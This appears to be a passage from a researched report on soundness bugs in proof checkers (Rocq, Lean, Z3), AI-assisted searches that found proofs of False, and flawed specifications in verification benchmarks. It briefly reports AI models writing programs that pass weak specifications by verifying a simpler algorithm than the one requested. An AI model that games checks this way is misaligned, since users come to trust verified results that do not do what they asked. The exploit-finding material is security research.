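Some bugs lasted a long time. One mistake in the handling of universes entered Rocq in May 2006, and the developers fixed it in August 2019. The versions of coqchk that they tried also accepted the resulting false proof. They rated the risk of a user running into this bug by chance as moderate, but rated most of the other bugs as unlikely or left the rating blank.

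### The vulnerabilities registered in August 2026

In August 2026 at least five more Rocq entries appeared in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Three of them concern the guard checker:

- It overlooked calls between functions that a user defines together. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) dates this mistake to Coq 8.20 and the fix to Rocq 9.2.0.
- It did not follow a recursive call that a function makes through one of its own arguments. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with this one, which Rocq 9.2.0 also fixed.
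- It went on using stored information about a type after the type had changed, as VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes.

The other two concern settings that let a user switch off universe checking. Rocq kept two copies of one such setting, and closing a module restored only one of them. Rocq then reported that the check was on while the kernel accepted terms that the check should have rejected. No fix existed when Vasilev (2026) opened the Fedora Linux ticket *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* on 24 August. Fedora closed the ticket on 6 October with Rocq 9.3.0.

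The last entry is a gap in `Print Assumptions`, the command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. It could fail to report when part of a proof was built with universe checking off. According to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, coqchk rejects the resulting file.

Some of these bugs were known before their registration date, so they were not a sudden wave. Rocq 9.2.0, released in March, had already fixed two of them, and the gap in `Print Assumptions` was one of the six open bugs on the 2024 list. By 21 November, OffSeq had found public exploit code for the bug in calls between functions, but no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

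Rocq's soundness bugs are concentrated in the guard checker, including all three inconsistencies fixed in Rocq 9.1. MetaRocq's proofs assume that the guard checker is correct. Verifying it would therefore probably improve Rocq's soundness more than verifying any other remaining part of the kernel.

### Stérin's experiment

In March 2026 Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to search for proofs of False in proof checkers. The search took about 72 hours of computation, and experts gave the model hints. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (the independent Lean checker) and none in Lean's official kernel.

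Finding seven critical bugs in Rocq took three days. At the historical rate of one to two and a half a year, its developers and users would have needed three to seven years.

The three systems did not get equally good hints, so the results don't establish that Lean's kernel was the safest. A good hint can replace days of searching, so a system whose experts supplied better ones would show more bugs even if it had no more to find. Without a separate run in which every system got the same help, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the kernels rather than the hints.

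Claude found zero soundness bugs in the Lean kernel in March, but it missed one that another AI-assisted search found in July. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected by this bug, which made the false Collatz disproof possible.

The two failures in nanoda matter less than they may seem to, because most people who run it also run the official kernel, and a false proof would have to pass both.

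### Lean before and after July 2026

Carneiro recalls that Lean's early developers said it would avoid Rocq's troubles because it had simple foundations and external checkers. Lean 3 largely did avoid them. For Lean 4, the developers added three features to the kernel to make it faster: arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in access to the fields of a record. A bug in the arithmetic let the kernel accept a proof of False in 2022, and bugs in the other two features did the same in 2026.

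The first of the AI-assisted finds came in July, when Patrick Hulin discovered a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. Exploiting the bug required running a malicious program inside the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted by more direct means, so the developers did not regard the bug as a new danger.

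The Collatz disproof appeared three days later, and the developers then went through the kernel looking for related mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, some of them fixes for soundness bugs and others extra checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, all found with the company's internal models. Fixes for those came out on 21 August in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Altogether that makes eight confirmed soundness bugs:

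| Release with the fix | Mistake | What still caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | One kind of definition could contain a variable that nothing had introduced | Rechecking an exported proof |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | A flaw in the system that controls what files share | Rechecking an exported proof |
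| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise that some universe levels could turn out to be Prop | nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | A user's names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | Rechecking an exported proof |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The answer to an equality question could depend on earlier questions | nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A test for propositions answered "no" when it should have rejected the term | Probably Lean4Lean |
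| 4.33.1, 21 August | A counter that keeps track of memory overflowed | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

AI models helped to find at least five of the eight. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three that Selsam reported matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, because each needs a deliberately constructed input. The table leaves out Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relied on string handling outside the kernel. It also leaves out bugs in an old version of GMP, a library for large-number arithmetic that Lean's portable Linux releases had used. Those bugs could produce unsound results in rare cases.

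The equality bug grew out of the kernel's non-transitive equality test, which Lean's experts had discussed for years. By itself, that test only makes the kernel reject some valid proofs. But to save time, the kernel also cached earlier results by grouping equal terms. Once it had matched A with B and B with C, all three were in one group, and it then treated A and C as equal even if it could not confirm this directly. The same comparison could therefore fail at one point and succeed at another, and a carefully built definition could exploit the change. Lean now caches a result only for the exact pair of terms it compared.

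No single extra checker would have caught everything in the table. nanoda accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions, and the release notes list no separate nanoda bug that could explain this, so it probably shared the official kernel's mistake. Lean4Lean had the bug with nested types because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. It also runs on Lean's runtime, so it may have been exposed to the memory bug. Requiring the official kernel, Lean4Lean and a current nanoda to agree would have protected a user from the known version of every bug in the table. This is good evidence for using several checkers and for choosing ones with different origins.

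Since the release of 21 August, the kernel also checks the recursors it derives for inductive types instead of assuming they are right, and by default it refuses to compute with numbers that take up more than 128 MB. These checks make the kernel longer, which advocates of small kernels dislike, but they can only make it reject more proofs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which nobody had yet proved or disproved. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", which had no unfinished steps and relied on no axioms. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

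In his postmortem, which skybrian quotes, de Moura traces the acceptance of the false proof to the temporary copies that the kernel makes when it checks nested inductive types. These copies dropped any parameter that none of the type's constructors used, so the kernel never checked the argument given for it. Lean's front end does check these arguments, so an ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, but a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could.

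nanoda did check the parameter, but a week-old version of it had a different fault. When a proof took a field out of a record, that version did not confirm the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported the fault, and nanoda's author had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's file needed both mistakes to pass both checkers, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

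On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura proposed a fix within the hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and the patched release is dated the same day.

It is still unclear how the model came to combine two unrelated bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find bugs like this, which would explain why several turned up at once. The finds by Hulin and Selsam fit this explanation, since they came from different people within a few weeks.

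The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker. That is true, but the false proof also confirms that a second checker protects much better against accidents than against someone who searches each checker for bugs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as writing that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs.

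### Wrong answers from Z3

Most of what people know about soundness bugs in Z3 comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Knowing the right answer for a generated formula is difficult, but researchers have found several ways to do it.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, combined formulas whose answers they already knew. Take two satisfiable formulas:

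```
x > 10 and x < 20
y < 5
```

The fuzzer introduces a new variable z to stand for x + y. It can then replace some occurrences of x with z − y:

`x > 10 and z − y < 20 and y < 5`

The new formula must also be satisfiable, because x = 11 and y = 4 satisfy the original formulas and adding z = 15 satisfies the new one. A solver that returns `unsat` is therefore wrong. A similar method produces formulas that must be unsatisfiable. In four months the researchers found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, and 29 of them were soundness bugs. Solver researchers use that term for both a wrong `sat` and a wrong `unsat`.

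*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020), by the same three researchers, describes a simpler method that found many more bugs. They took existing formulas, swapped one operator for another of the same type, for example < for ≥, and gave the result to Z3 and CVC4. If one returned `sat` and the other `unsat`, at least one of them had to be wrong. About a year of testing led to 819 confirmed bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs. CVC4 had 27 of those, which leaves 157 for Z3. The developers fixed 685 of the 819.

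Only a wrong `unsat` makes a verifier accept a bad program. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Christakis and colleagues (2020) looked for this error. They built formulas around values chosen in advance, so every formula had a solution and any `unsat` was wrong. They found 29 such bugs across seven solvers, including Z3.

Z3's 157 bugs against Rocq's 49 don't make Z3 three times as dangerous. Many of the Z3 bugs gave a wrong `sat`, needed options that verifiers don't use, or concerned data such as text strings, which rarely matter to Verus. The tests are also about six years old, and Z3 has changed a great deal since. However, Z3's total covers one year, while Rocq's covers some twenty.

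How people found the bugs is a better basis for comparison than how many they found. A fuzzer that swaps operators at random, using no knowledge of Z3's code, repeatedly found wrong answers. Most of the 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel required a definition that no ordinary Lean file could contain. Z3 is therefore more likely than Lean's kernel to mislead an honest programmer, although no one has measured how often an ordinary Verus query triggers a wrong `unsat`.

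Verus does not seem to have a public list of soundness bugs like Rocq's, so its record is harder to judge. Programmers can catch some mistakes by choosing points in a function that they know the program can reach and asking Verus to prove False there. If Verus succeeds, either their assumptions contradict each other or the verifier has a bug. This check would miss a bug that affects only the query they care about.

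### Whether anyone has lost a result

Mathematicians do not appear to have withdrawn any important accepted theorem because of a soundness bug in Rocq or Lean. One reason is that people who write proofs in good faith start from true statements. A bug may let them skip a step, but the theorem usually still holds once they fill the gap.

Rocq's list contains some near misses. One of Rocq's libraries about sets used the axiom that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. For years, nobody noticed that this axiom contradicted the guard checker's rules, so anyone who used the library could in principle have proved anything. In 2014 the developers fixed the problem by making the guard checker stricter, which allowed them to keep the library's theorems.

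Enrico Tassi exposed another bug, in how Rocq saved its compiled files, by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library of formal mathematics. The developers thought a user could trigger this bug by accident. The bug in 32-bit multiplication was potentially worse, because every calculation with one kind of large number came out wrong on the affected computers.

Rechecking limits the damage when a bug is found. A proof term doesn't change, so anyone can run it through the repaired kernel, which takes minutes for all of Mathlib. The most important recent proofs have had more scrutiny. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that members of the Lean community had checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, with checkers they had built themselves. The Riemann proof came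 after the summer's fixes and passed several checkers.

The lack of known losses is weaker evidence for software verified with a solver. Some projects stay on an old version of Z3 because upgrades can break proofs. In 2023, F⋆ was still using a 2019 release, which came out before most of the fixes that the fuzzing campaigns prompted. If a wrong `unsat` had let a bug into a finished program, its developers might well have blamed something else when the program failed.

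### Whether AI finds bugs faster than developers add them

Most of the evidence suggests that the burst of discoveries in Lean came from better searching rather than a worsening checker. The nested-type bug had been in Lean 4 since its early versions. If the other seven also arose after Lean 4's announcement in 2021, the eight bugs accumulated at a rate of between one and two a year. The developers then fixed all eight in a month. During that month, at least, AI-assisted searching helped remove known bugs far faster than they had arisen.

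The average counts only bugs that someone has found, so the true rate could be much higher, and it is weak evidence of how many remain. New bugs may also appear faster if the kernel keeps gaining features, and each repair could go wrong. The fix for the test for propositions, for instance, had to be applied twice because another file contained its own copy of the old code.

Finding a bug helps only if somebody fixes it. Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. Rocq's problem with the two copies of a setting was public for about six weeks before Fedora could offer a corrected version, and the gap in `Print Assumptions` had been listed as an open bug since at least 2024. As bugs become easier to find, the time between a report and a fix may matter more than the number of bugs.

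### What a fair comparison would need

These records do not show which design is safest. Rocq's developers have kept a careful list of soundness bugs for two decades, which makes Rocq look worse than a system without such a list. In 2026, people did far more AI-assisted searching for bugs in Lean than in HOL Light, whose kernel is much smaller. Z3 has been tested automatically on a larger scale than the public record shows for the kernels.

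A fair test would give the same model the same computing time and equally detailed documentation for every checker, with no hints from experts. It would count a false proof only if it passed the checks that careful users run, which for Lean means exporting the proof and rechecking it. For Verus, the model would have to produce a Rust program that Verus accepts but that visibly breaks its specification. Repeating the test after each round of fixes would show whether the bugs are running out.

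The organisers could also plant bugs of their own. If the model found 18 of 20 planted bugs in one checker and no others, that would be fairly strong evidence that few similar bugs remained. Finding no others would be very weak evidence if the model had caught only 2 of the 20.

Another way to estimate how many bugs remain in a checker is to compare two independent searches, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 8 bugs, another finds 6, and 4 are the same. The second search found half of the first one's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, and the total is about 12. The searches together found 10, which leaves about 2. The estimate is too low if some bugs are much easier to find than others, since both searches will tend to find the easy ones. Even so, it would be a better guide to the remaining bugs than any list of the ones already fixed.

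## Whether the specification says what was meant

The midpoint function's postcondition, lo ≤ r ≤ hi, also accepts a function that always returns lo. A better one is:

`2r ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2r + 1`

The sum here is an ordinary whole number, so it never wraps. For 200 and 250 it is 450, so r has to be 225. Returning 200 fails because 450 is greater than 401. For each pair of inputs, only the average rounded down satisfies the condition, which also implies lo ≤ r ≤ hi.

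This postcondition also specifies how to round, which the word "midpoint" does not. In the range from 3 to 4, both numbers are equally close to the middle. A search routine that sets hi to r needs the answer 3, because with 4 the range would never shrink and the routine would run forever. Someone who asks for a midpoint may not have thought about rounding, and no checker can determine which answer they wanted.

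### How specifications fail

| Failure | Example for the midpoint function | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | lo ≤ r ≤ hi | A function that always returns lo verifies |
| Vacuous | The precondition requires both lo ≤ hi and hi < lo | Every function verifies, because no input meets the precondition |
| Copied from the code | r equals (lo + hi)/2, calculated in 8 bits | The faulty program verifies, and 97 counts as the right answer for 200 and 250 |
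| Contradictory | 2r = lo + hi | No program verifies, because no whole number works for 3 and 4 |
| Missing a property that matters | 2r ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2r + 1 | A program that counts up from lo one step at a time verifies, however slow it is |

A contradictory specification usually does little harm, because the programmer notices that no implementation passes verification. It becomes dangerous if someone tells the verifier to assume it without proof, since callers can then prove anything. A vacuous precondition is normally noticed when another verified function calls the code and cannot prove the precondition. The outermost function of a program has no verified caller, so a mistake in its precondition can go unnoticed.

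AI models already write programs that pass verification but lack properties the specification left out. The specifications in *ALGOVERI* do not limit running time, and Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested. One example was a version of union-find, a method for tracking which items belong to the same group, that omitted the step that keeps later lookups fast. Zhao and colleagues had to use another language model to check that each verified program used the right algorithm.

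Secrecy is harder to specify. A function that compares passwords may always return the right answer but take longer when more of the letters match, so an attacker who times it can guess the password letter by letter. A postcondition about the result cannot rule this out.

### Errors in specifications written by people

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. For each task, people spent about 25 minutes writing a reference specification and another 15 minutes reviewing it. Given only the English description, an AI model writes its own specification and has to prove it equivalent to the hidden reference. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

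Thakur and colleagues wanted to stop models from copying the program out of the specification. In one task, the program must return true exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. A model can paste that sentence into a program almost unchanged, so they replaced it with four statements:

1. If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
2. If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
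3. If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
4. If the sum is more than w, the result is false.

The last two statements restate the first two. None of the four requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies them. The paper presents this specification as a model of good design.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters report this error among many others in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave all 161 tasks to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent could not prove its specification equivalent to the reference because the two differed, it had to decide whether one was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the English, and support its decision with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers based their final list of errors on Claude's runs, which they inspected themselves.

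Errors were found in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. One more task had a faulty supporting definition. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts were not used to compile the list of faulty tasks, flagged 77 of the 81 between them.

In 48 of the 80 faulty specifications, the author had misused Lean's notation or rules. Fifteen of these used "and" where they needed "if … then", and twelve lacked parentheses. Another 21 specifications described the wrong behaviour. One described decryption instead of encryption, and another described finding the smallest prime number in a list instead of the largest. Some errors matter only for unusual inputs, such as a request to write a number in base 0, so the faulty half of the benchmark is not necessarily useless. But one specification accepts a program that always answers "YES".

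Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For 34 of the 81 tasks, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification, and Lean correctly accepted the proofs.

### Errors in specifications written by AI

The agents' own specifications were better than the human ones. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude produced a valid specification for 91.3% of the tasks in its first run and for 98.8% in at least one of three runs. Kimi reached 87.0% over two runs. However, a specification counted as valid if the agent that wrote it judged it to be a fair reading of the task, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work. Most of Claude's mistakes were missing requirements. After the researchers added written guidelines, Claude found 2 of its specifications to be wrong, down from 10.

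Results are worse on harder problems. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems for Verus. Experts wrote 91 of the specifications, and an AI coding agent drafted the rest, with at least two experts reviewing each one. The paper reports that 132 of the specifications, or 13.1%, needed correction. The experts' ordinary review caught 45 of them, running the postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs exposed another 60, and further review found the remaining 27. In one problem, the program has to return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and the draft specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

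Xie and colleagues also asked ten models to write the specifications in a single attempt. The best, GPT-5.5, got 57.2% right, although it wrote correct ordinary code for 97.5% of the problems. This could be so far below Claude's score on CLEVER because the problems were harder, the models got no feedback from the verifier, and tests and experts, rather than the model that wrote the answers, judged them. Today's models are stronger, so both sets of percentages are probably out of date. The 60 errors that expert reviewers missed are more worrying, because people don't get better at reading specifications when models improve.

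### Checking what follows from a specification

One way to test a specification is to prove properties that should follow from it. For example, if lo is less than hi, a midpoint that rounds down should be less than hi. This follows from the stronger postcondition but not from lo ≤ r ≤ hi, which allows r = 4 when lo = 3 and hi = 4. This method finds only problems that someone thinks to look for. A contradictory specification passes all such tests, because every statement follows from a contradiction, so it is also necessary to prove that some result meets the specification.

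For some of the hardest problems in *ALGOVERI*, Zhao and colleagues proved that each clause could be satisfied and showed what went wrong without it. For example, if a sorting specification doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, a program can satisfy it by returning any sorted list.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, automated a similar process for 2,045 Rust programs translated into Lean. One AI agent proposes properties that a program should have, and the pipeline discards trivial and vacuous ones. A second agent, which cannot change the properties, tries to prove or disprove them. A disproof reveals a mistake in either the program or the property. But the first agent sees the whole program as well as the original problem, so it may describe what the program does instead of what the problem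 requires. If the program has a mistake, the property could then include the same mistake and still be proved.

### Testing a specification on examples

Programmers can also test a specification before the program exists, by checking that it accepts right outputs for known inputs and rejects wrong ones. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example in which GPT-4 specified a function that finds the elements two lists share. Its postcondition required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but an empty list always meets it. A test with the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 exposes the problem, because the specification accepts 2 alone as well as the right answer, 2, 3. Changing "if" to "if and only if" corrects it, by also requiring every element that appears in both lists to be in the result.

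*VeriContest* does this with a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. To produce them, an AI model writes subtly broken versions of each program, another tool makes small mechanical changes to the code, and correct outputs are altered directly. A tool called Post2Exe turns postconditions into programs that can run on these examples.

Some specifications are hard to test in this way. Post2Exe could not convert 15% of the postconditions, often because they contained a statement about infinitely many values. The failure rate rose from 5.3% for easy LeetCode problems to 18.0% for hard ones. Zhao and colleagues add that replacing a statement about infinitely many values with a few concrete values can weaken the specification under test.

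*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combined tests with proofs for 189 Lean tasks. Its evaluator first uses an AI prover to try to show that a model's specification and the reference specification imply each other. If the prover fails, the evaluator tests the model's specification on examples, with a median of 5 right and 12 wrong ones per task. The reference specifications also had to pass these tests, yet the company Harmonic later reported errors in 10% of them. In *CLEVER*, another group's random testing flagged only 18 tasks as defective, while the audit found 80 faulty references.

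### Changing the program

Mutation testing puts a small mistake into a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. For example, if a midpoint function's postcondition is only lo ≤ r ≤ hi, the function still verifies after (hi − lo)/2 is changed to (hi − lo)/3. Verification fails if the postcondition requires r to be the midpoint.

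In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. They examined 284 of the changed versions that still passed verification by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 57 versions. Some changes pass because they don't affect the program's behaviour. For example, shifting a binary number one place to the right gives the same result as halving it. A rejected change isn't conclusive either, because the verifier may only have failed to prove that a loop stops.

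A related tool, IronSpec, changes the specification instead, trying a stronger version and checking whether the original program still verifies. If it does, that suggests the specification could be stronger. Amaral and colleagues report that IronSpec found two faults in 14 Dafny methods.

Faulty programs can test the verifier as well as the specification. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes testing a prover on 32 faulty variants of one program, all of which it was supposed to reject. The author worried about bugs in both the prover and the long specification.

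Mutation testing cannot detect a misunderstanding that the program and the specification share. Suppose a program computes the midpoint (lo + hi)/2 in 8-bit arithmetic, where the sum can overflow, and the specification requires the same overflowed result. Almost any change to the program breaks the proof, so the specification looks very strong. An example written by someone who knows that the midpoint of 200 and 250 is 225 would reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to use examples from a person even when an AI writes everything else.

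### Comparing two specifications

A proof that two specifications are equivalent covers every input, which no set of examples can do. When the proof fails, the difference between the specifications often shows which one is wrong. The audit of CLEVER found most of the errors this way. But if both specifications contain the same mistake, the proof will still succeed, as happened when GPT-5.4 reproduced errors in two of the reference specifications.

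Two specifications can differ without either being wrong. In 13 CLEVER tasks, the English description allowed a reading that differed from the reference, and the benchmark rejected that reading. Claude wrote specifications for up to four readings of each of 105 tasks, but only 15 of the 290 specifications matched the reference.

CLEVER's definition of equivalence also has a loophole. Two specifications count as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them, so any two that no program can meet are equivalent, whatever they require. For the midpoint, "2r = lo + hi" and "r is below lo and above hi" would be equivalent, because each is impossible to meet for some inputs. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them.

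Most software projects have no reference specification. A team could have two people or two AI models write specifications independently and then try to prove the two specifications equivalent, but that doubles the work and someone still has to settle the disagreements.

### Translating back into English

People who cannot read Lean or Verus could ask an AI to translate a specification into English and compare the result with what they wanted. The translator should not see the original request, because it may repeat the request instead of describing the formula. Even an accurate translation can mislead a hurried reader. The faulty palindrome specification becomes "the result is true only if the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w", which sounds right unless the reader notices "only if". Lahiri lists explanations of formal properties among the hardly explored ways for people to check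 specifications.

### Intent formalization

Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri proposed in March 2026 that researchers make specifications a priority in their own right. He defines intent formalization as the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A program that does either could be proved correct against a matching specification, even if the user wanted the other.

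Lahiri doesn't insist on a full specification for every program. A few tests may settle the likely misunderstandings. Programmers who need more can add conditions that the program checks as it runs, or specifications that a tool such as Verus proves for all inputs. In some narrow fields, a specification can be complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. A system called 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 network formats this way, starting from their English descriptions.

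The main difficulty is that only the user can confirm that a specification is right, so Lahiri and his colleagues try to ask users as few questions as possible. Their tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which the programs give different outputs, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is correct. For the midpoint function, the question might be whether the answer for 3 and 4 should be 3. Each reply eliminates some candidates, and the approved examples become tests.

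In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. However, the tool's own developers ran the study, which was small and used short benchmark problems. Users also see a question only where TiCoder's candidate programs disagree, so if every candidate rounds up, they will never see a question about rounding.

Lahiri's list of open problems includes both software with many interacting parts and changes to existing programs. When a user asks for a bug fix, the specification has to describe the new behaviour and everything that should stay the same. Much of the old behaviour, including some that nobody intended, may be recorded only in the code.

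### Whether people can simply read the specification

A common reply to these worries is that a specification is much shorter than the program, so a person can read it. This is true of sorting, where a few lines cover every possible algorithm, and of compression, but less so elsewhere. In *VERINA*, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program 38. In *VeriContest*, the medians are 26 lines for specifications and 33 for programs. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal leaves about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description for people to read.

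Sometimes the specification has to repeat the calculation. MD5 turns a file into a short code by mixing its bits in a fixed sequence of steps, and no simpler description determines the result. Thakur and colleagues left it out of CLEVER partly for this reason. Such a specification can still be useful if its author copies it from the published standard rather than from the program being verified. A reader can then compare it with the standard line by line, and the proof shows that a faster version gives the same answers. A company's tax or billing rules may be just as long, but often no equally precise document defines them.

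Length is also a poor guide to how many mistakes a reader will miss. CLEVER's specifications were mostly short and people had reviewed them, but half were wrong. CLEVER had made the task harder by avoiding anything a model could copy, so an ordinary project might do better. But the expert reviewers for *VeriContest* still missed 60 faulty postconditions. Two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not run, and 10 of those 21 turned out to be incomplete. Reading works best together with examples of wrong answers, because the reader can then consider a particular case instead of the logic in general.

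Almost all of this evidence comes from single functions with a clear purpose, so it doesn't show how often specifications for large systems are wrong. A useful experiment would give two groups of developers the same AI-written programs, some faulty, and the same amount of time. One group would read the code and its tests, while the other would read a verified specification with examples. Customers would decide beforehand what the programs should do in several hundred cases, which neither group would see. If the second group approved fewer faulty programs, specifications would be worth reading even when they are as long as the code. Repeating the experiment with specifications of 20, 200 and 2,000 lines would show whether the advantage holds at the size of real software. Companies that use verified programs could also record whether each failure came from the specification, unverified code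 or the checker.

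## Whether the theorem holds of the program that runs

Even with the right specification, a theorem can be true of the code in the proof and false of the code on the machine. In Lean, the midpoint function might look like this:

```
def mid (lo hi : Nat) : Nat := (lo + hi) / 2

theorem mid_between (lo hi : Nat) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ mid lo hi ∧ mid lo hi ≤ hi := by
  unfold mid; constructor <;> omega
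```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers of any size, so the sum never wraps and the theorem is true. It should also hold for the compiled Lean program, which uses as much memory for a number as the number needs. But suppose a programmer copies the formula into code that uses 8-bit numbers. The result for 200 and 250 then depends on the language, and in Rust even on the compiler's settings:

| Version of (lo + hi)/2 | Result for 200 and 250 |
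|---|---|
| Lean, `Nat` | 225 |
| Lean, `UInt8` | 97 |
| C, `unsigned char` | 225 |
| Rust, `u8`, debug build | The program stops with an error |
| Rust, `u8`, release build with default settings | 97 |

C gets the right answer because it widens 8-bit numbers before adding them. To apply the Lean theorem to any of the other programs, someone has to show that the program behaves like `mid`, and three of the four don't.

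### Routes from a theorem to machine code

Programmers can connect a theorem to a running program in several ways. All of them require trust in the specification, the checker and the hardware. The last column lists what else users have to trust.

| Route | What the proof covers | What else users trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program in Lean and compile it | The Lean program | Lean's compiler and runtime, and a C compiler |
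| Write it in Rocq and extract it | The Rocq program | The extractor, the OCaml compiler and runtime, and any hand-written OCaml code |
| Translate Rust into Lean with Charon and Aeneas | The Lean translation | Both translation tools and the Rust compiler |
| Verify Rust in place with Verus | The Rust source | Verus's translation into formulas and the Rust compiler |
| Compile C with CompCert | The assembly code behaves like the C source | Formal descriptions of C and assembly language, some unverified passes, the assembler and the linker |
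| Compile with CakeML | The machine code behaves like the source | A formal description of the processor and a small amount of support code |
| Check the binary, as for seL4 | The machine code behaves like the verified C source | A formal description of the processor and hand-written assembly code |

The last three routes need a separate proof that the source program meets its specification. A verified compiler would translate the faulty midpoint function into machine code with the same fault.

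### Compiling a Lean program

Lean's compiler turns a program into C, and a C compiler turns that into machine code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists both compilers among the things that users of a compiled program must trust, along with any faster code that a library substitutes for a definition.

The bogus Fermat proof from Trail of Bits relied on a mismatch in such a substitute. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position in a string, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. A programmer could therefore have proved that such a request reveals nothing about the string, even though the running program would have revealed all of it. The Lean team fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself after five days.

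Some projects avoid Lean's compiler. SampCert is a Lean library that generates the random noise used to protect individuals' privacy in published statistics, and Amazon runs it in one of its data-sharing services. According to slides from a June 2026 Lean talk, its developers wrote their own extractor for the deployed code, so users trust that extractor instead of the compiler.

### Extracting a program from Rocq

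Rocq's extractor removes the proofs from a Rocq program and prints the rest as code in another language, usually OCaml. The argument that removing the proofs preserves a program's results existed only on paper until recently, as *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) recounts. The MetaRocq project, then called MetaCoq, has since checked that argument in Rocq.

OCaml's type checker rejects some programs that Rocq accepts, so the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, which makes OCaml treat a value as having whatever type the context needs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) say in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that they know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code. They add that few other large projects use the extractor, so it has not had much testing.

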